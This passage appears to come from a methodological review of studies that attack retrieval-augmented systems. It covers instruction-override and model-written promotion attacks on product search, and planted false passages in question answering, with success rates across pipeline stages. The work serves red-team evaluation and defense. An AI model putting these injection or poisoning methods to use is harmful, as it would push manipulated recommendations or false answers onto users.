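A researcher can check how far to trust a fixed-context result by testing the same document twice, first in a hand-picked context and then in the collection, where the retriever has to find it. Yin and colleagues did this with attacks on product search, and Su and colleagues made a looser comparison using general-knowledge questions. In both studies, the fixed-context tests overstated the damage in some cases and understated it in others.

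### Testing each document twice

Before altering anything, the researcher runs every query through the clean system and saves the retrieved list, the reranked list, the context and the answer. The researcher then uses the saved rankings to choose which documents to attack. Yin and colleagues chose the products that the reranker had placed sixth and tenth out of ten. The generator received only the first five, so the clean system never recommended these products, and the researchers could attribute any later recommendation to the attack.

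Each altered product then went through two tests. In the frozen test, it took a fixed place in a saved list of ten candidates. In the end-to-end test, it replaced the original product in the collection, and the researchers rebuilt the index and ran the whole system again. If they had not rebuilt the index, the retriever would have ranked the altered product by its original text, because the index would still have held that text's word counts and vectors.

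In the frozen test, the reranker still chose five of the ten candidates, so the test skipped only retrieval. One passage in the study instead says the altered product replaced the original among the five products given to the generator, but a product ranked sixth or tenth isn't among those five.

For every query, Yin and colleagues recorded whether the retriever returned the altered product in its top ten, whether the reranker put it in the top five, and whether the generator named it among three recommendations. In the fixed-context test, the altered product is always in the top ten.

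A false page written from scratch, such as the one about Dupixent, has no clean rank, so the researcher has to choose its position in the frozen list. The result may depend on that choice, so it makes sense to test several positions.

### Seven attacks on product search

Yin and colleagues used a collection of Amazon products and drew 200 queries for BM25 and 200 for a dense retriever, with 55 queries appearing in both samples. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as both the reranker and the generator.

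The seven attacks came from three families. One attack, an instruction override, adds a fixed command to the product's description. Three are model-written. A language model drafts promotional text and revises it in response to the target system's output. These three differ in style and are labelled "reasoning", "review" and "tree search" here. The other three are gradient-based, meaning they use the target model's internal calculations to find strings of text that raise the product's chances.

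On average, the attacks were less successful in the full pipeline. For products that started in tenth place, the share of queries with a successful recommendation fell from 28.5% in the frozen test to 21.4% in the full pipeline with BM25, and from 31.5% to 24.0% with dense retrieval. The change for individual attacks ranged from a loss of 29 percentage points to a gain of 4.5.

The table shows this spread. The fourth column gives the success rate one might expect from the full pipeline, calculated by multiplying the frozen success rate by the share of altered products that the retriever returned. All figures are percentages of the 200 queries, and the gradient-based rows average three attacks.

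| Attack and retriever | Success in frozen test | Retrieved in full pipeline | Product of the two | Success in full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override, BM25 | 41.0 | 50.5 | 20.7 | 12.0 |
| Instruction override, dense | 46.0 | 68.0 | 31.3 | 17.5 |
| Reasoning, BM25 | 44.5 | 91.0 | 40.5 | 48.0 |
| Reasoning, dense | 54.5 | 98.5 | 53.7 | 59.0 |
| Review, BM25 | 51.5 | 89.5 | 46.1 | 46.5 |
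| Review, dense | 58.5 | 95.0 | 55.6 | 47.0 |
| Tree search, BM25 | 57.0 | 89.5 | 51.0 | 39.5 |
| Tree search, dense | 56.5 | 87.0 | 49.2 | 41.0 |
| Gradient-based, BM25 | 1.8 | 72.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Gradient-based, dense | 1.7 | 77.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The product of the frozen score and the retrieval rate matches the measured rate well for the review attack with BM25. It is far too high for the instruction override and the tree search, and too low for the reasoning attack. A researcher who knew only those two numbers would therefore not know whether to adjust the estimate up or down.

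### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The counts below show where the estimates fail. Each is the number of queries, out of 200, for which the altered product was still a candidate at that stage.

| Stage | Instruction override, BM25, frozen | Instruction override, BM25, full | Reasoning, dense, frozen | Reasoning, dense, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 200 | 101 | 200 | 197 |
| In the generator's five | 130 | 31 | 130 | 145 |
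| Recommended | 82 | 24 | 109 | 118 |

With the instruction override, the retriever dropped almost half of the altered products. Yin and colleagues say this happened because the added command diluted the words and meaning that matched the query. If retrieval had been the only cause of loss, about 41 recommendations would have remained, but there were 24.

The rest of the loss came at the reranker. It put 65% of the altered products in the top five in the frozen test, but only 31% of those retrieved in the full pipeline. It also moved products up from tenth place less often in the full pipeline (48 of 101) than in the frozen test (146 of 200). The generator did not add to the loss, since it recommended 77% of the products it received in the full pipeline and 63% in the frozen test.

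With the dense retriever, the reasoning attack lost only three products at retrieval, and the reranker put 74% of the survivors in the top five, up from 65% in the frozen test. Yin and colleagues explain that this attack's text overlaps closely with the query, which raises its retrieval score. Taken alone, the gain of nine recommendations could be due to chance. But the attack also did better in the full pipeline with BM25, and from sixth place with both retrievers. With dense retrieval, its success rate from sixth place rose from 55.0% to 75.5%, a difference too large to be due to chance.

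#### Same products, different order

The multiplication assumes that the queries with surviving products are typical and that the reranker treats those products as it did in the frozen test. Researchers can check which assumption fails. Altering one product leaves the scores of the others almost unchanged, so if the altered product stays in the retriever's top ten, the other nine should be the same as before. The reranker then receives the same ten products in both tests, and only their order and the mix of queries can differ.

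For the instruction override with BM25, a researcher could calculate the frozen success rate on just the 101 queries with a surviving product. If it is close to 24%, their rate in the full pipeline, the surviving products belonged to queries where the attack was weaker anyway. If it is still about 41%, the change in order is responsible. A researcher can't tell which explanation is right from the published averages, because they don't link the two tests query by query.

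*Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends record-keeping that would make this possible. One identifier links each trial's results from retrieval to the final answer. At every stage, the researcher reports how many of the original trials remain and what share of the trials that reached the stage passed it. Reporting only the second figure can make an attack look strong when few documents reached that stage.

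Qian and colleagues also replotted the product search results as the share of attacks remaining after each stage. With the dense retriever, the reasoning attack falls from 98.5% at retrieval to 72.5% after reranking and 59.0% after generation. The frozen test ended at 54.5%, so this decline is not evidence that the pipeline weakened the attack. Plotting the frozen results on the same axes would keep readers from drawing that conclusion.

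### Did earlier tests exaggerate the danger?

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overstated how well these attacks work, and that the gradient-based attacks and the instruction override mostly fail before reaching the generator. Their evidence is good for the instruction override, at least relative to the frozen test. It is much weaker for the gradient-based attacks, because these succeeded for 2.5% of queries or fewer even in the frozen test from tenth place. The retriever dropped about a quarter of the products carrying gradient-based attacks, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway.

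The reranker didn't cause most of these failures either. Yin and colleagues also tested the attacks without the retriever or reranker, giving all ten products directly to the generator. The gradient-based attacks still succeeded for only 1.0% to 2.2% of queries when the attacked product started in tenth place.

This generator-only test is the closest of the three to the protocol the study criticises, in which earlier researchers fed the attacked document straight to the model. It therefore checks the claim more directly. The table gives the percentage of successful recommendations, averaged over the two retrievers.

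| Attack | Tenth place: generator only | Tenth: frozen, with reranker | Tenth: full pipeline | Sixth place: generator only | Sixth: frozen, with reranker | Sixth: full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 11 | 44 | 15 | 27 | 45 | 29 |
| Reasoning | 31 | 50 | 54 | 62 | 56 | 70 |
| Review | 30 | 55 | 47 | 65 | 58 | 66 |
| Tree search | 78 | 57 | 40 | 82 | 56 | 56 |
| Gradient-based (average of three) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
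| All seven | 22 | 30 | 23 | 39 | 33 | 33 |

From tenth place, the generator-only test, which skips both stages, gave almost the same average as the full pipeline (22% against 23%) because large errors cancelled out. It understated the reasoning attack by 23 points and the review attack by 17, and overstated the tree search by 37. From sixth place, it overstated the average by 6 points.

The fall from 30% to 23% that the study emphasises appears only in comparison with a frozen test that includes a reranker. Adding a reranker helps most of these attacks. In a separate comparison of frozen tests, Yin and colleagues found that reranking raised average attack success by 16.5 points, and that passing on only the top five products then reduced it by 4.6 points. A test with a reranker but no retriever therefore includes a stage that often promotes altered products, without the earlier stage that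 can remove them.

These comparisons are limited because the generator received ten products in one test and five in the others. The study also doesn't report how often the generator would have recommended the unaltered products from the same positions. It picks three out of ten, so some of the 13% for gradient-based attacks from sixth position may be ordinary recommendations. Earlier studies used other products, models and positions, so the table can't show how much their published success rates, about 80% for the strongest attacks, would change in a full pipeline.

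The results support the conclusion that a fixed-context test can badly overestimate or underestimate the effect of a single attack. For documents in sixth place with dense retrieval, even the average was higher in the full pipeline (34.1%) than in the fixed-context test (31.4%).

### Opposite preferences for position

The reranker and the generator have opposite position biases, which may explain part of the error. The table shows how large these biases were when Yin and colleagues swapped altered products between sixth and tenth place. The figures are for products that the clean system had ranked tenth.

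| Attack | Reranker puts it in the top three, from sixth → tenth | Generator alone recommends it, from sixth → tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 31% → 66% | 13% → 11% |
| Reasoning | 43% → 59% | 39% → 31% |
| Review | 44% → 62% | 40% → 30% |
| Tree search | 40% → 58% | 87% → 78% |

A frozen test that always puts the altered product in tenth place therefore gives it a favourable position for the reranker. In the full pipeline, a product that survives retrieval can be anywhere from first to tenth. If the products that contained the instruction override and survived retrieval were often in the middle of the list, that would help explain why the reranker promoted so few of them.

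This can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning attack did better when the retriever set its position. The swap covered only two of the ten positions, and the reranker may also favour products at the very top of its input. To find out, a researcher would need to test all ten positions and record where the retriever put each surviving product.

The swap also used only frozen lists, so its effect in the full pipeline is still unmeasured. It could be smaller there, since Cuconasu and colleagues measured position effects of up to 5 points in controlled contexts, but these nearly disappeared with retrieved passages.

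### How far the product results apply

The retrieval losses depend on where the products started. On average, the retriever dropped 20% of the altered products that began in tenth place and 11% of those that began in sixth. Even a harmless edit may push out a product near the cutoff, and the study has no control for this. Adding neutral text of the same length to the same products would show how much of the loss is specific to the attacks. The loss also depends on how many candidates the retriever passes on. The main text gives ten, but an appendix describes a reranker that chooses its top ten from 40, in which case retrieval would remove fewer products.

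The sample doesn't represent ordinary searches either. Yin and colleagues balanced it so that a quarter of the tenth-placed products fell into each of four relevance categories, from exact matches to irrelevant products. Products that complement what the shopper wants are one of these categories, but they make up only about 5% of the labels in the full data. Balancing makes the categories easier to compare, but the averages don't estimate how often attacks would succeed in a real shop.

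The pipeline used Qwen3-8B as both reranker and generator. The gradient-based attacks were tuned on this same model, so their failure is stronger evidence of weakness than it would be against an unfamiliar model. But text that a model ranks highly as a reranker may also be more likely to influence its output as a generator, so a system with two different models might block more of the model-written attacks.

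Yin and colleagues also conclude that the choice of retriever mostly doesn't matter. They base this on the 55 queries that both samples share, too few to rule out moderate effects. The clearest difference was for the reasoning attack, which dense retrieval ranked about 2.2 places higher than BM25 did. That difference would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing seven attacks at two positions.

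The subject matter also limits the comparison. The test ranked products only by their titles and descriptions, while real shops also use ratings and sales, which an attacker can't easily fake. All seven attacks were prompt injections. A false page about Dupixent may survive retrieval at a rate closer to the 87% to 98.5% for the model-written attacks than to the 50.5% for the instruction override with BM25, but this is a guess until somebody runs the same comparison on health pages. The attacks that failed may also do better if they are designed for the full pipeline, since Nie and colleagues found that one such attack kept nearly all of its success there.

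### Five retrievers and six models

Su and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, keeping the models and prompts the same while changing the retriever.

They planted five false passages for each question and searched with five dense retrievers: two versions of Contriever, two of DPR (introduced by Karpukhin and colleagues), and ANCE. The table shows how often a planted passage ranked first, how often at least one was in the top ten, and GPT-4o's F1 score when it answered from the top ten with a neutral prompt.

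| Retriever | Natural Questions: ranked first | In top ten | GPT-4o score | HotpotQA: ranked first | In top ten | GPT-4o score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 59% | 94% | 68 | 98% | 100% | 57 |
| Contriever-MS | 88% | 99% | 63 | 98% | 100% | 58 |
| DPR-Single | 54% | 83% | 75 | 83% | 97% | 45 |
| DPR-Multi | 47% | 86% | 76 | 83% | 97% | 56 |
| ANCE | 66% | 89% | 70 | 97% | 100% | 48 |

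On Natural Questions, the two DPR retrievers returned planted passages least often and gave GPT-4o its best scores. Su and colleagues conclude that DPR is more robust and that choosing a robust retriever is critical.

The HotpotQA results don't support that conclusion. DPR-Single tied for the lowest exposure, yet it gave the lowest score for GPT-4o and for three of the other five models. Exposure in the top ten ranged only from 97% to 100%, so it can't explain a 13-point range in GPT-4o's scores. DPR-Single may have returned more planted passages per question, or weaker genuine ones. The reported exposure rates show only whether at least one planted passage was present. Counting all the planted passages and running each retriever on the clean collection would help distinguish these explanations.

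In separate tests, Su and colleagues also planted true passages written by the same procedure as the false ones. On Natural Questions, DPR-Single ranked a true passage first for 75% of questions and a false one first for 54%. With Contriever, the figures were 69% and 59%. This suggests that some retrievers favour passages with correct answers, perhaps because these are closer to the passages they were trained on. The tests don't show which kind would rank higher if both were in the collection.

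#### One false passage against the full system

The same study allows a rough comparison with a fixed context. For each question set, the first score comes from the test in which the model received only one false passage, and the second is the range across the five retrievers in the full system. All scores are F1 with the neutral prompt.

| Model | Natural Questions: one false passage | Full system | HotpotQA: one false passage | Full system |
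|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59 | 76–84 | 34 | 57–70 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 63–76 | 50 | 45–58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35 | 45–60 | 45 | 29–45 |
| Llama 3 70B | 51 | 51–65 | 40 | 42–56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49 | 37–52 | 38 | 17–24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 25–42 | 35 | 19–27 |

Models often did worse in the full system than when their context contained only a false passage. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B did worse in the full system with every retriever. GPT-4 Turbo did better in the full system on Natural Questions, but no better or worse on HotpotQA.

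The full system could return up to five planted passages, and the controlled tests showed that scores fall as more false passages are added to the context. It also returned genuine passages, which may have helped the stronger models more. Claude's score may also have risen because it declined to answer less often when it had ten passages, even if it was misled just as often. With a single false passage, it declined to answer 64% of the HotpotQA questions, which kept its score low. Su and colleagues don't report refusals for the full system.

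The prompt affected how much the retriever mattered. With the sceptical prompt, GPT-4o's scores on Natural Questions ranged only from 83 to 86 across the five retrievers, compared with 63 to 76 with the neutral prompt. Llama 3 8B's scores ranged from 28 to 45 with the sceptical prompt, about as wide a range as with the neutral one. With the sceptical prompt, switching from Contriever-MS to DPR-Single would improve Llama's score by about 15 points but GPT-4o's by only 3, although the retrieval rates are the same for both models.
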